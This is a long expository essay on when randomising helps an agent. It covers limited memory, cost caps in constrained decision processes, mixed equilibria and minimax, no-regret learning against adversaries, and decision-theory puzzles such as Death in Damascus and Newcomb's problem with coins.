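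The agent needs to return to its first guess after a long run of heads, but with two states it can't count them. Hellman and Cover showed in the 1970s that the best solution is to switch back at random. Each time the agent sees heads while guessing the 90% coin, it switches back with a probability of about 0.03. It therefore returns after about 30 heads on average, and it is right about 77% of the time however long it watches.

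Animals may make a similar trade. Icard describes experiments by Machado in which pigeons earned food by pecking two keys in sequences that used every short pattern equally often. For patterns of one or two pecks, the birds learned fixed routines such as left-left-right-right. For patterns of three, the shortest routine that uses them all equally is eight pecks long. No bird learned it, and almost all ended up pecking in sequences that statistical tests could not distinguish from chance.

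### A cap on average cost

A coin can also help an agent with a perfect memory if the agent must keep its expected total cost within a limit. Engineers model such problems as *constrained Markov decision processes*, in which the agent moves through a series of states, collecting rewards and incurring costs.

In the simplest example, an agent chooses once between acting, which has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and idling, which has a reward and cost of 0. Its expected cost may not exceed 0.5. Without a coin, the agent can only idle, so its reward is 0. With a coin, it can act with probability 0.5, for an expected cost of 0.5 and an expected reward of 0.5. The averaging argument still applies, since this reward is an average of 1 and 0, but the agent can't use the pure strategy that earns 1 because its cost exceeds the limit.

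Whether the coin helps depends on whether the budget limits the average cost or the cost of each run. If the cost must stay within 0.5 on every run, the agent can never act, and the coin is again useless. A cap on the average makes more sense for a company with thousands of agents drawing on one budget than for a car's fuel, since a car could meet that cap and still run out half the time.

Repetition can replace the coin. An agent that faces the same choice 100 times, with a cap of 0.5 per step on average, needs only a clock or a counter to act on every second step and earn the full 0.5 per step. Over 101 steps, it can act only 50 times and earns 0.495 per step. The environment can also supply the randomness, for example if the agent acts only on requests that arrive in an even-numbered millisecond. Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2018), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes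 with Borel state spaces*, prove more generally that some optimal policy needs no coin if the starting state and every later state are spread so finely that no single state has a positive probability.

Even when a coin helps, the agent may need it in only one state. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) reports a theorem of Feinberg and Shwartz that, for problems with one cap and a fixed starting state, some optimal policy chooses at random in at most one state, and only between two actions.

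Designers often want to avoid randomness altogether. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. But ruling out randomness makes planning harder. A computer can efficiently find the best random policy under a cap on average cost, but finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. McMahan's algorithm gets close to the best deterministic policy in polynomial time.

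Unlike the driver, an agent with a cap on its average cost needs only one random draw per run. It can toss a coin at the start and then act at every step or at none. But it needs a new draw for each run. If every run starts from the same seed, the agent either always acts or never acts, and if it always acts, its average cost is twice the cap.

### Can noise beat thought?

Users of the forum LessWrong have long disputed whether randomness is ever more than a stopgap. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and rationality, argued in several essays that it is not. He endorsed a version of the averaging argument that a reader called Nominull posted under the essay *Lawful Uncertainty* (2008).

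*Worse Than Random* applies this to a lock with 160,000 combinations. An algorithm that tries 0-0-0-0 forever will almost certainly never open it. Random guessing takes 160,000 tries on average, and trying the combinations in order takes half as many. Yudkowsky concludes that adding randomness helps only if some step of the algorithm was doing worse than chance, and that anyone who has noticed this can usually use that knowledge to write an algorithm that beats the random one. He allows exceptions for intelligent adversaries and for cases where the improvement wouldn't justify the extra computation.

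Some mathematical results seem to contradict this, including one examined in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*. A program takes yes-or-no advice from n experts and halves the weight of each expert that gets an answer wrong. If the program always follows the side with more weight, and the best expert makes m mistakes, the program makes at most 2.41(m + log2 n) mistakes. If it instead picks a side at random, with probability proportional to that side's weight, its expected number of mistakes is at most 1.39m + 2 ln n. With 16 experts and m = 100, the limits are about 251 and 145.

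Yudkowsky replies that these limits describe the worst case, which here is an environment that can predict a deterministic program's answers but not the coin. If the environment also had a copy of the random bits, the better limit would no longer hold. On ordinary problems, where nothing is working against the program, Yudkowsky expects the deterministic version to do better.

In a 2014 reply, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt accepts the averaging argument but objects that it requires a probability distribution over what the agent will meet, which a designer often lacks. Engineers want a software component that works on any input. If it works well only when its inputs follow a certain distribution, nobody can tell from a single input whether they do, and every program that calls the component depends on the same condition. A randomised component can come with a guarantee for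 each input separately. Scientists likewise assign patients to treatments at random because they can't list everything that might otherwise distort the comparison.

Another of Steinhardt's examples resembles the cost cap. A seller values an item at $800, and a buyer values it at $1,000 but has only $500, so no ordinary sale is possible. But if the buyer pays $450 for a 50% chance of getting the item, each of them gains $50 on average.

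An example from Icard shows where the two sides differ. A restaurant owner wants to estimate how many different people visited in a year, without keeping a list. A program can give each name a number between 0 and 1, using a randomly chosen formula that always gives the same name the same number, and store only the smallest number so far, which tends to be smaller the more different visitors there are. No deterministic method with so little memory gives a good estimate for every possible sequence of visitors. Icard counts this as a case of limited memory. But the program chooses its formula once, at the start, so the averaging argument applies. For any known distribution of visitors, some fixed formula does at least as well on average, so the coin is valuable only if the owner wants a guarantee for every sequence.

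The two sides are closer than they sound on the effort of thinking, since Yudkowsky grants that exception. Limited memory is a stronger challenge to the claim that randomness can't beat thinking. Icard quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that any randomised method has a better non-randomised rival that takes more thinking. For example, trying a lock's combinations in order is better than trying them at random, but it requires remembering the last one tried. The absent-minded driver can't work out which junction they are at, however long they think. A designer who can give the driver one bit of memory should do so, because it is worth three times as much as the best coin. If a privacy rule or a test design rules out the memory, the driver can do no better than the coin.

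## Playing against an opponent who learns or anticipates

The averaging argument no longer applies if an opponent can work out the agent's choice or learn it from past play. Randomizing can then help the agent a lot, provided that it uses the right probabilities and the opponent can't see the random outcome.

### Working out the odds

Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, had people play a series of games once each, including a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes. Foster writes the prizes in terms of a base prize u and a multiplier k:

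| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row ku, Column u | Row u, Column 2u |
| Row plays Bottom | Row u, Column 2u | Row 2u, Column u |

Row prefers the outcomes Top-Left and Bottom-Right, and Column prefers the other two outcomes. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because in every cell one player would do better by switching.

To find the equilibrium, suppose that Row plays Top with probability p. Column's expected payoffs are

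Left: pu + 2(1 − p)u = (2 − p)u

Right: 2pu + (1 − p)u = (1 + p)u

If the probability p that Row plays Top is below 1/2, Column should always play Left, but then Row should always play Top. If p is above 1/2, Column should always play Right, but then Row should always play Bottom. Left and Right give Column the same expected payoff only when p = 1/2, so Row must play Top half the time.

Now suppose that Column plays Left with probability q. Row's expected payoffs are

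Top: kqu + (1 − q)u

Bottom: qu + 2(1 − q)u

These are equal when q = 1/k. In equilibrium, Column earns 1.5u and Row earns (2 − 1/k)u, which is 1.875u when k is 8.

The multiplier k applies to one of Row's prizes, but it affects only Column's odds. If k rises from 2 to 8, Row still plays Top half the time, while Column goes from playing Left one time in two to one time in eight. If Column kept playing Left half the time, Row would always play Top to try for the larger prize, and Column should then never play Left. Each player's odds depend on the other's payoffs because they have to leave the other with no reason to prefer one action over another.

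Few people play this way. Foster reports that when k was 8, 96% of Goeree and Holt's participants in the role of Row chose Top, and that language models that reason before answering nearly always do too. A Column player who expected this would play Right and earn 1.96u on average, leaving Row with 1.04u.

### What the opponent knows

If Row cannot randomize and Column can predict its choice, Row gets only u, because Column plays Right against Top and Left against Bottom. With a base prize of $10 and k = 8, that is $8.75 less than Row would get in equilibrium.

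The result is very different if Column knows Row's odds but not the draw. Suppose Row lets Column see that it will play Top 49% of the time. Column then expects 1.51u from Left and 1.49u from Right, so it plays Left, and Row earns 4.43u on average.

| What Column knows before choosing | Row's best plan when k = 8 | Row's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Row's actual choice | Either action | u |
| Neither the choice nor the odds (equilibrium play) | Top half the time | 1.875u |
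| Row's odds but not the draw | Top slightly less than half the time | Almost 4.5u |

Row can earn the amount in the last row only if it is committed to its odds. Once Column has settled on Left, Row would prefer to play Top every time, and a Column who suspected this would go back to Right. A program with a private coin could be committed in this way if Column can read its code.

### The minimax theorem

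A more cautious Row might want to maximize the payoff it can guarantee whatever Column does. When k is 8, playing Top with probability p earns (1 + 7p)u against Left and (2 − p)u against Right. The smaller of these payoffs is highest at p = 1/8, where both are 1.875u. Row's equilibrium probability of 1/2 guarantees only 1.5u. An analyst therefore has to decide whether the agent should play its part in an equilibrium or protect itself against the worst case, because the two goals require different probabilities.

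When k is 2, they call for the same odds. The two players' prizes then add up to 3u in every cell, so whatever one gains, the other loses. Game theorists call such games *zero-sum*, since subtracting a constant from the payoffs makes them add up to zero. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 says that in any finite two-player zero-sum game

max_p min_q V(p, q) = min_q max_p V(p, q)

where V is Row's expected payoff, and p and q are the two players' mixed strategies. The left side is the most that Row can guarantee if Column knows Row's odds. The right side is the least that Column can hold Row to if Row knows Column's odds. Both are 1.5u when k is 2. Without coins the two sides differ, since Row can guarantee only u and Column can only hold Row to 2u. With private coins, a player in a zero-sum game can publish its odds and lose nothing.

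Zollman gives the example of Annie Duke, a professional poker player who once faced Erik Seidel. Seidel knew her play well and adapted faster than she did whenever she changed it. Duke stopped trying to keep up, chose a strategy that minimised her largest possible loss, and won. One match is weak evidence, but the reasoning is sound, because a minimax strategy limits losses however fast the opponent learns.

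### Being wrong every time

Computer scientists study repeated play against a hostile opponent under the name *prediction with expert advice*. The expert-weighting program described earlier is an example. An agent's *regret* is the number of mistakes it makes minus the number the best single expert makes over the same rounds.

An agent must answer A or B in each of 10,000 rounds, and its regret is measured against the better of two experts, one who always says A and one who always says B. If the agent is deterministic, an adversary with a copy of it can work out each choice and make the other answer correct, so the agent is wrong all 10,000 times. Exactly one expert is wrong in each round, so the better one makes at most 5,000 mistakes, and the agent's regret is at least 5,000. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) uses this argument to prove that no deterministic algorithm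 can guarantee fewer than twice as many mistakes as the best expert. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) calls the underlying result Cover's impossibility result.

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) points out that an adversary can choose all its moves before play begins, since it knows what a deterministic algorithm will do. The adversary can force more regret when the agent has more actions to choose from. Suppose the agent picks one of ten actions in each of 10,000 rounds, and the adversary always makes that action the only bad one. The agent chooses badly in every round, but some action is bad in at most 1,000 rounds, so the agent's regret is at least 9,000.

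Tests on ordinary data can miss this weakness. Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms are a standard deterministic way to choose among options with unknown average payoffs. They do well when each option's payoffs come from a fixed distribution, but *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* warns that this success doesn't carry over to payoffs chosen by an adversary.

### Exponential weights

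Tossing a fair coin in each round limits the agent to 5,000 mistakes on average, whatever the adversary does, as long as it can't see the toss. But the agent would also make 5,000 mistakes if A were correct every time. The *exponential weights* algorithm, also called Hedge, does well in both cases. Like the randomised program described earlier, it chooses in proportion to the experts' weights. Each expert starts with a weight of 1, and a mistake multiplies it by exp(−η) instead of halving it, where η is a learning rate. With N experts and n rounds, its expected regret is at most

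(ln N)/η + nη/8

*Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates this bound, which comes from a textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi. The bound is lowest when η = sqrt((8 ln N)/n), where it equals sqrt((n/2) ln N). For two experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.024 and the bound is just under 59. The agent's expected number of mistakes is therefore at most 5,059 against an adversary that doesn't see its draws, and at most 59 if A is always correct.

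With a learning rate this small, the odds shift slowly. If the A expert has made 10 more mistakes than the B expert, the agent follows B 56% of the time. If the gap is 100 mistakes, it follows B 91% of the time.

The proof tracks the total weight of all the experts, which starts at N. In a round where the agent has probability m of making a mistake, the total falls to at most exp(−ηm + η²/8) times its previous value. The total can never be less than the best expert's own weight, exp(−ηL*), where L* is that expert's final number of mistakes. If M is the agent's expected number of mistakes over all the rounds, then

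exp(−ηL*) ≤ N exp(−ηM + nη²/8)

Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives the bound on M − L*. The bound holds because whenever the agent is likely to be wrong, the experts who were wrong lose weight, and the total weight can't fall below the best expert's weight.

The algorithm is not quite the best possible for two experts. *Optimal anytime regret with two experts* (Harvey, Liaw and colleagues, 2020) credits Thomas Cover with showing that if the agent knows the number of rounds n in advance, the lowest achievable regret is about sqrt(n/(2π)), or 40 over 10,000 rounds. Otherwise, the paper proves, the best guarantee after t rounds is about 0.653 sqrt(t), or 65 after 10,000.

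### What the adversary must not see

All of these guarantees require the adversary to choose each round's answer without seeing the agent's draw for that round. *Online Learning* (2019) states this condition explicitly and allows the adversary to use the agent's earlier draws. Harvey and colleagues note that an adversary who sees the current draw can easily make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, just as it can against a deterministic agent. Seeing only the earlier draws gives the adversary no extra power if the number of rounds is fixed in advance. If the adversary can choose when to stop, seeing those draws helps it slightly, because it can wait until the agent has had a run of bad luck.

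If the adversary can see past choices, the agent also needs fresh draws. Suppose the agent picks a single random number between 0 and 1 at the start, and follows the A expert whenever that number is below A's current probability. The adversary can calculate this probability in every round, because it depends only on past answers. It predicts that the agent will repeat its last choice and makes that choice wrong, which moves the probability step by step towards the hidden number. When the agent switches, the adversary knows that the number lies between two neighbouring values of the probability, and it can predict every later choice. The agent is right at most twice in 10,000 rounds. An adversary that has to write down all the answers beforehand can't do this, and against it the single number gives the same expected regret as fresh draws.

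Some agents don't need randomness because they can split their action among several options. In the main version of the problem that Harvey and colleagues study, a deterministic algorithm divides its weight among the experts and incurs the weighted average of their losses. An investor can do this by putting 56% of a fund into one stock and 44% into another. A security firm with one guard and two gates can't split the guard, so it has to choose a gate at random.

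*Experts with Lower-Bounded Loss Feedback* (2020) observes that low regret is a clear measure of success only when the opponent doesn't react to the agent. Regret compares the agent with each expert against the moves the opponent actually made, but an adaptive opponent would have moved differently against an agent that followed one expert throughout. Low regret can still matter for a group of players, because if all of them achieve a stronger form of it, their play over time approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which each player does best to follow a recommendation drawn from a joint distribution.

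### Running short of coins

Making a fresh draw in every round uses up randomness. Budinich and Fortnow show that n rounds of matching pennies against an unlimited opponent take n random bits, and they also work out what players can achieve with fewer. They call a pair of strategies a γ-equilibrium if neither player could gain more than γ per round, on average, by changing strategy. They prove that one exists if and only if both players have at least (1 − γ)n random bits.

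For example, suppose two players each have 90 coin tosses for 100 rounds. They can toss for the first 90 rounds. Then one always shows heads and the other alternates between heads and tails. Either player could win all of the last ten rounds by changing strategy and would gain an average of 0.1 pennies per round over the whole game, so this is a 0.1-equilibrium.

The proof explains why each missing coin costs about a penny. It uses the opponent described earlier, who lists the player's possible sequences and bets with the majority. If a share p of the remaining sequences agree on the next play, the opponent wins 2p − 1 pennies on average, and the list also gets shorter. If we count each halving of the list as one bit, the list shrinks on average by

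H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

bits. This quantity is called entropy, and for any p from 1/2 to 1, 2p − 1 and H(p) add up to at least 1. In each round, then, the player gives up at least one unit in total, partly in pennies and partly in bits of secrecy. A player with 90 bits and 100 rounds must lose at least 10 pennies on average.

Hubáček and colleagues extend the result to any source of randomness by counting entropy instead of coins. For example, a language model that picks heads 73% of the time uses 0.84 bits of entropy per round, so an opponent can win at least 0.16 pennies per round on average. The opponent can do much better by always betting on heads, which wins an average of 0.46 pennies per round.

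Far fewer coins are enough if neither player can search such a long list. Budinich and Fortnow prove this for players limited to polynomial time, meaning their computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. In long enough games, the players can come very close to equilibrium with only n^δ coins each, for any δ above 0, if they use a pseudorandom generator to stretch them into a longer sequence. With δ = 1/2, each player needs 1,000 coins for a million rounds. This works if and only if one-way functions exist, since without them each player could efficiently predict and beat the other.

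An even shorter seed can be enough for a player who can compute for longer than the opponent. Under a further assumption about how hard some problems are, Budinich and Fortnow prove that such a player needs only a multiple of log n coins against an opponent whose computing time is at most a known power of n. A more powerful opponent could search all the possible seeds, so an agent that relies on such a short seed is assuming a limit on its opponent's computing power.

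Players who care less about later rounds also need fewer coins. If each round counts for 10% less than the one before, 66 coins are enough even if the game never ends. Both players become predictable after the 66th round, but the remaining rounds count for so little that neither player can gain as much as 0.01 pennies in total by switching strategy.

### When tossing has a cost

Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, analyse a version of rock-paper-scissors in which randomising carries a larger deduction from a player's payoff than playing a fixed action. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the deduction is 1 for running a deterministic program and 2 for a randomised one. This game has no equilibrium. Whatever the opponent does, some single action does at least as well as any mixture before deductions, and its deduction is smaller, so neither player would randomise in equilibrium.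 But if neither randomises, at least one of them would do better by switching to another action.

The same reasoning applies to any extra penalty for randomizing, however small, but a small penalty does little harm in practice. If tossing a coin lowers a player's payoff by 0.01, two players who both choose among the three actions with equal probability could each gain only 0.01 by giving up the coin. The game then has no exact equilibrium, but these strategies are an approximate equilibrium with an error of 0.01.

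Halpern and Pass also describe a version that doesn't penalise tosses directly and penalises computation only beyond a limit. A program that must stop after T fair tosses has 2^T equally likely results, which it can't divide into three equal groups. With ten tosses, the closest split is 342, 341 and 341 out of 1,024. There is again no exact equilibrium, but an opponent who knows about the imbalance gains only about 0.001 per round. Halpern and Pass prove that equilibria do exist under certain natural conditions, such as when randomising carries no penalty.

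Halpern and Pass also apply the idea of costly computation to sport. Tennis players and penalty takers don't randomise perfectly, but they only need to look random to an opponent who will put limited effort into predicting them. Rock-paper-scissors champions don't choose their moves with equal probability, and Halpern and Pass point out that they couldn't hope to beat anyone if they did. A player who follows the equilibrium strategy is protected from exploitation but gives up the chance to exploit a weaker opponent.

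### Why bother to toss?

If tossing a coin reduces a player's payoff, the equilibrium breaks down because randomizing brings no gain to offset the loss. In the game with k = 8, if Column plays Left one time in eight, Row earns 1.875u from Top, Bottom or any mixture of the two. Row therefore has no reason to choose the equilibrium odds over any others, and it is unclear why Column should expect Row to play Top half the time.

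The objection is weak against an opponent who can detect the agent's odds. In ordinary matching pennies, a player who starts showing heads 75% of the time will soon lose three rounds in four. The objection is stronger in a game that strangers play once. Game theorists have two well-known replies for such cases, and neither requires anyone to toss a coin.

John Harsanyi's reply, known as *purification*, is that real players never have exactly the payoffs in the table. Each has small private reasons, perhaps a passing mood, to favour one action. Zollman illustrates this with matching pennies between Ann, who wants the coins to match, and Bob, who doesn't. Each gets a private bonus for showing heads, drawn independently and uniformly from between −0.1 and 0.2 pennies. In equilibrium, Ann shows heads when her bonus is above 0.046 (51% of the time), and Bob shows heads when his is above 0.053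 (49% of the time). Neither chooses at random, and each strictly prefers the action they take except exactly at the threshold. As the bonuses shrink towards zero, both frequencies approach 1/2, as in the equilibrium without bonuses. Harsanyi proved that the frequencies also approach those of the equilibrium without bonuses in most games of interest.

Robert Aumann's reply, described earlier, treats a player's odds as the other players' beliefs about that player. This also explains why Row's odds depend on Column's payoffs. Row's 1/2 is Column's belief about Row, and Column's payoffs determine that it is the only belief that makes Column indifferent between its actions.

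On either reply, an agent doesn't need a coin if it can keep its opponent guessing some other way. Zollman notes that poker writers advise players to let their decisions depend on details such as how long they have been at the table, because an opponent who doesn't know which details count can't learn the pattern. But if a program in Row's position bases its choices on a log file that Column can also read, Column can predict every choice, and Row gets u.

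## Choosing after a predictor has already guessed

A predictor guesses before the agent chooses, so tossing a coin can't change the guess, but it can make the guess more likely to be wrong. The value of a toss therefore depends on which random events the predictor could foresee, and the best-known examples often don't fully specify these.

### Death in Damascus

In an old story, a man meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus, because their appointment was in Aleppo. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper turned this into a decision problem in 1978. *Death in Damascus* quotes their version, in which Death works from an appointment book written weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions. A traveller dies if the book names the city they will be in tomorrow, and otherwise survives. The traveller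 knows all this, but not which city the book names.

Suppose survival is worth 10 and death 0, and the traveller thinks the book names Damascus with probability x. CDT values the two cities at

Aleppo: 10x

Damascus: 10(1 − x)

But x depends on what the traveller expects to do. A traveller who is nearly sure of staying in Damascus should expect Death to be there, which makes Aleppo look better. Once they lean towards Aleppo, Damascus looks better. EDT avoids this cycle because Death is almost certainly in whichever city the traveller picks, so both cities are worth about 0 and EDT is indifferent between them.

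*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) describes a version of the problem in which a CDT agent values its life at $1,000, going to Aleppo costs $1 and Death's predictions are never wrong. An agent that starts out 90% sure it will stay values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899. This makes it more likely to flee, so it updates its probabilities and recalculates both values. It repeats this until it is 50.05% sure it will stay, when the two options have equal value. The agent still dies every time, and almost half the time it has also paid $1. EDT recommends staying, which saves the $1.

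Causal decision theorists disagree about what the agent should do once its deliberation settles on probabilities for its options. Harper held that it should choose at random with those probabilities. James Joyce allows it to take any option that still has some probability, and to pick among them in any way. Frank Arntzenius thinks the theory only determines what the agent should believe. On all three views, something still has to break the tie, and the story leaves open whether Death can foresee it.

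### A toss for sale

In his 2014 paper "Dicing with Death", the philosopher Arif Ahmed added a merchant to the story. For a small fee d, the merchant will toss a fair coin and send the traveller to Aleppo on heads and Damascus on tails. Death can foresee whether the traveller will buy the toss, but not how the coin will land.

EDT recommends buying the coin for any fee d below 5, which is half the value of the traveller's life. A traveller who tosses the coin survives half the time, for an expected utility of 5 − d, while one who picks a city without it can expect about 0.

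Lu (2018) confirms in *On Dicing with Death* that CDT never recommends buying the coin toss. Wherever Death is waiting, the coin sends the traveller to the other city half the time, so the toss is worth 5 − d whatever x is. The values of the two cities, 10x and 10(1 − x), average 5, so at least one is always 5 or more. Going straight to one of the cities therefore looks better than paying, whatever the traveller believes about where Death is.

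Ahmed regards this as a counterexample to CDT, since it seems worth paying a tiny fee to turn near-certain death into an even chance. Soares and Levinstein agree. In their version the coin costs $1, and CDT never buys it because it values the coin at $499 and always values going to one of the cities at $500 or more. They argue that buying the coin makes the agent opaque to Death, even though Death has already written in the book.

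Soares and Levinstein's proposal, *functional decision theory* (FDT), treats a choice as the output of a procedure that Death also ran when making the prediction. If the agent's procedure outputs "Aleppo", Death's copy did too. Choosing either city is therefore worth nothing, and FDT recommends buying the coin. Soares and Levinstein accept that some other version of CDT might also recommend buying it.

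### What else can Death foresee?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replied to Ahmed in a 2017 blog post, also called *Dicing with death*. A CDT agent that can't settle on a city ends up undecided, and something in its head then breaks the tie. To the agent, this looks like a coin toss. Ahmed assumes that Death can foresee the tie-break but not the merchant's coin, and Schwarz points out that this is only one of four possibilities:

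| What Death can foresee | CDT recommends | CDT earns on average | EDT recommends | EDT earns on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Leave it to the tie-break | 5 | Buy the toss | 5 − d |
| Only the coin | Leave it to the tie-break | 5 | Go to either city | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | Apparently, leave it to the tie-break | 0 | Buy the toss | 5 − d |
| Both | Apparently, leave it to the tie-break | 0 | Go to either city | 0 |

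If Death can foresee neither the traveller's tie-break nor the merchant's coin, the tie-break already serves as a free private coin, and buying another wastes money. If Death can foresee only the merchant's coin, the toss is worthless and EDT permits going to Aleppo, where Death will be waiting. A CDT agent in the same case remains undecided and survives half the time. EDT does better than CDT only when Death can foresee the tie-break but not the coin, which is the case Ahmed chose.

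The first two rows are less damaging to EDT than they look, because they assume that the EDT agent doesn't consider leaving the choice to its own tie-break. If it did, it would value that option at 5 and earn as much as the CDT agent. The last two rows depend on Death seeing the agent's mind better than the merchant's coin, or seeing both equally well.

An analyst can often find out which row applies to a program. Anyone with the code can predict a program that breaks ties by taking the first option on its list. Soares and Levinstein have their CDT agent break the tie with a "pseudo-random" mental coin. The agent sees no pattern in the coin, but Death can predict it. The same is true of a pseudorandom generator if Death has copied the seed. If the same program could pay to use a hardware random-number device that Death can't predict, it would face exactly Ahmed's problem.

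### When no choice is stable

Schwarz then questions whether CDT recommends the tie-break when Death can foresee it. In Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, an agent compares each option with its current state of indecision and leans further towards any option that looks better. Being undecided is normally worth the average of the options the agent is undecided between, but there are exceptions, for example when indecision itself is painful.

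A tie-break that Death can foresee is another exception. An undecided traveller can then be certain of dying, so indecision is worth 0. Going straight to Aleppo, staying in Damascus and buying the toss all look better, so the traveller can't remain undecided. The same reasoning applies without a merchant, so the 50.05% at which Soares and Levinstein's agent settles is also unstable if Death foresees the tie-break.

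Settling on a city doesn't work, for the reason given in Gibbard and Harper's story. Settling on the toss doesn't work either, because if the traveller is sure to buy it, Death has had to guess and is equally likely to be in either city. Going straight to Aleppo is then worth 5, while the toss is worth 5 − d, so the traveller should save the fee. Philosophers call an option *ratifiable* if it still looks best by CDT once the agent supposes that it has chosen that option, and here no option is ratifiable.

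Schwarz finds this awkward but not absurd. To explain why, Schwarz makes the penalty for the toss more severe, so that the traveller loses both arms. A traveller who is certain to choose the toss should notice that going straight to Aleppo offers the same even chance of survival without losing both arms. On this view, people favour the toss because they see that the two cities are clearly bad choices and assume that one of the three options must be rational.

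Schwarz suggests that CDT might give no recommendation here, or that theorists might add a rule for ranking unstable choices. One such rule compares what each choice would be worth to an agent that had settled on it. The toss would be worth 5 − d and the other choices 0, so CDT with this rule would agree with EDT in choosing the toss. This version seems the most useful for somebody building an agent, because a program whose decision procedure returns no answer will fall back on its default action, which Death may also be able to predict.

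### Why Death might miss only the coin

Lu asks how Death could predict a tie-break that the traveller can't predict. Death might fit statistical models to the traveller's past, but the traveller has no record of choices like this one, since anybody who had often met Death would be dead or would have reason to doubt Death's predictions. Death might instead simulate the traveller's reasoning. Lu argues that a simulation would stop at the point of indecision, because what happens next looks random even to the traveller.

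The second argument is weak. A process can look random to the person it happens in and still be predictable to someone who knows more about it, just as a random number generator is predictable to someone who has its leaked seed. But Lu is right that Ahmed's story needs an explanation of this kind. Harper, for instance, assumed that Death could foresee the odds a traveller would use but not the result. On that assumption, a CDT agent doesn't need the merchant. Lu adds that the traveller could toss the penny instead of paying it as the fee.

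Lu also compares two penalty kicks. In both, the goalkeeper saves 99% of shots, and the kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the kick but leaves a small scar. In the first, the keeper watches the kicker's muscles and face until the last moment. Using the gadget deprives the keeper of information, so CDT recommends it. In the second, the keeper decides which way to dive when the kicker walks onto the pitch, then closes their eyes. Lu thinks the kicker shouldn't use the gadget in this case, because the keeper's decision can no longer change. Lu also thinks people want to buy Ahmed's toss because they picture the first case.

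A defender of EDT could reply that the keeper in the second case still saves 99% of ordinary shots. If that record applies to this case, kickers who use the gadget will score half the time and those who don't will score one time in a hundred. Lu grants that CDT agents will do badly in Ahmed's problem if the problem is genuine and they can't randomise, but faults the problem for in effect ruling that out.

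### Does the richer agent have the better theory?

Much of the case for buying the toss is that buyers live longer. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, shows that arguments of this kind can also count against EDT, using a game with a coin that the predictor can't see. The chooser sees a fair coin land and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon, who has predicted the chooser's strategy but not seen the coin, then guesses how it landed. The chooser's payoffs are:

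| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, chooser says "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, chooser says "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, chooser says "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, chooser says "Down" | 0 | 44 |

On heads, everybody says "Up". On tails, EDT recommends "Down", because a chooser gets 44 if the demon expects them to say "Down". But the announcement then reveals the coin, so the chooser gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, or 42 on average. Dmitri Gallow's version of CDT recommends "Up" on tails as well, so the demon learns nothing from the announcement and has to guess at random. The chooser then averages 127.

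Nearly all of that comes from the 400, which doesn't affect the choice on tails. If it were below 60, the EDT agent would earn more on average, though neither theory's recommendation would change. Weatherson concludes that a defender of EDT can't consistently argue for it from average earnings. There is also no single CDT to compare EDT with, since Weatherson counts four views among causal theorists about problems where each of two options looks best to an agent that expects to take it.

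### Newcomb's problem with a coin

The rule mentioned earlier, that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees a coin toss, comes from an endnote by Robert Nozick, who introduced Newcomb's problem in print in 1969. It covers any deliberate randomising, including letting the colour of the next object in view decide. Under this rule, an agent that randomises and takes one box with probability p earns 1,000(1 − p) dollars on average, less than it would get by taking both without randomising. An agent therefore can't use a coin to avoid the choice between one box and two.

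Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calls the restriction unmotivated, noting that people commonly use random strategies in games. Neal compares it to a rule that the predictor leaves the box empty if the agent's reasoning involves logarithms. *Newcomb's Problem*, an Alignment Forum page, also objects that the restriction makes the payoff depend on how the agent decides as well as on what it does. The page suggests assuming instead that the predictor can foresee coin tosses.

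The computer scientist Scott Aaronson offers a way to allow even coins that the predictor can't foresee. In the version that Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, describes, the predictor knows the agent's probability p of taking one box, and puts in the $1,000,000 with the same probability. The average payoff is

1,000,000p² + 1,001,000p(1 − p) + 1,000(1 − p)² = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

The three terms on the left are for taking only the opaque box when it is full, taking both boxes when it is full, and taking both when it is empty. The total is highest at p = 1, so EDT recommends taking one box for certain. CDT treats the chance that the box is full as already settled, so a higher p only reduces the chance of getting the extra $1,000. CDT therefore recommends p = 0. The theories disagree just as they did without the coin. In the comments on an earlier blog post, *Dude, it’s like you read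 my mind*, Aaronson stresses that the predictor needs to know only the probabilities, not the result.

But knowing the probabilities doesn't determine how the predictor should use them. Neal mentions that one could count a forecast of one-boxing as correct whenever p is at least 1/2. If the predictor fills the box on that basis, EDT's advice changes:

| How the predictor treats a coin | Average payoff from a fair toss | EDT's best probability of taking one box |
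|---|---|---|
| Leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises | $500 | 1 |
| Foresees the result and acts on it | $500,500 | 1 |
| Fills the box with probability p | $500,500 | 1 |
| Fills the box if p is at least 1/2 | $1,000,500 | 1/2 |

CDT recommends taking both boxes under all four rules. The $1,000,500 in the last row also requires an agent that is bound to act on the coin's result. An agent that knows it used a fair coin can work out that the box is full, and if the coin selects taking one box, both theories will then recommend taking both boxes instead. A predictor that foresaw this would leave the box empty.

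### How a coin breaks the accuracy condition

Neal uses a similar deduction to show that coins can undermine philosophers' usual statement of the problem. That statement assumes that the predictor is equally reliable whichever choice the agent makes, and that nothing else the agent knows should change its estimate of that reliability.

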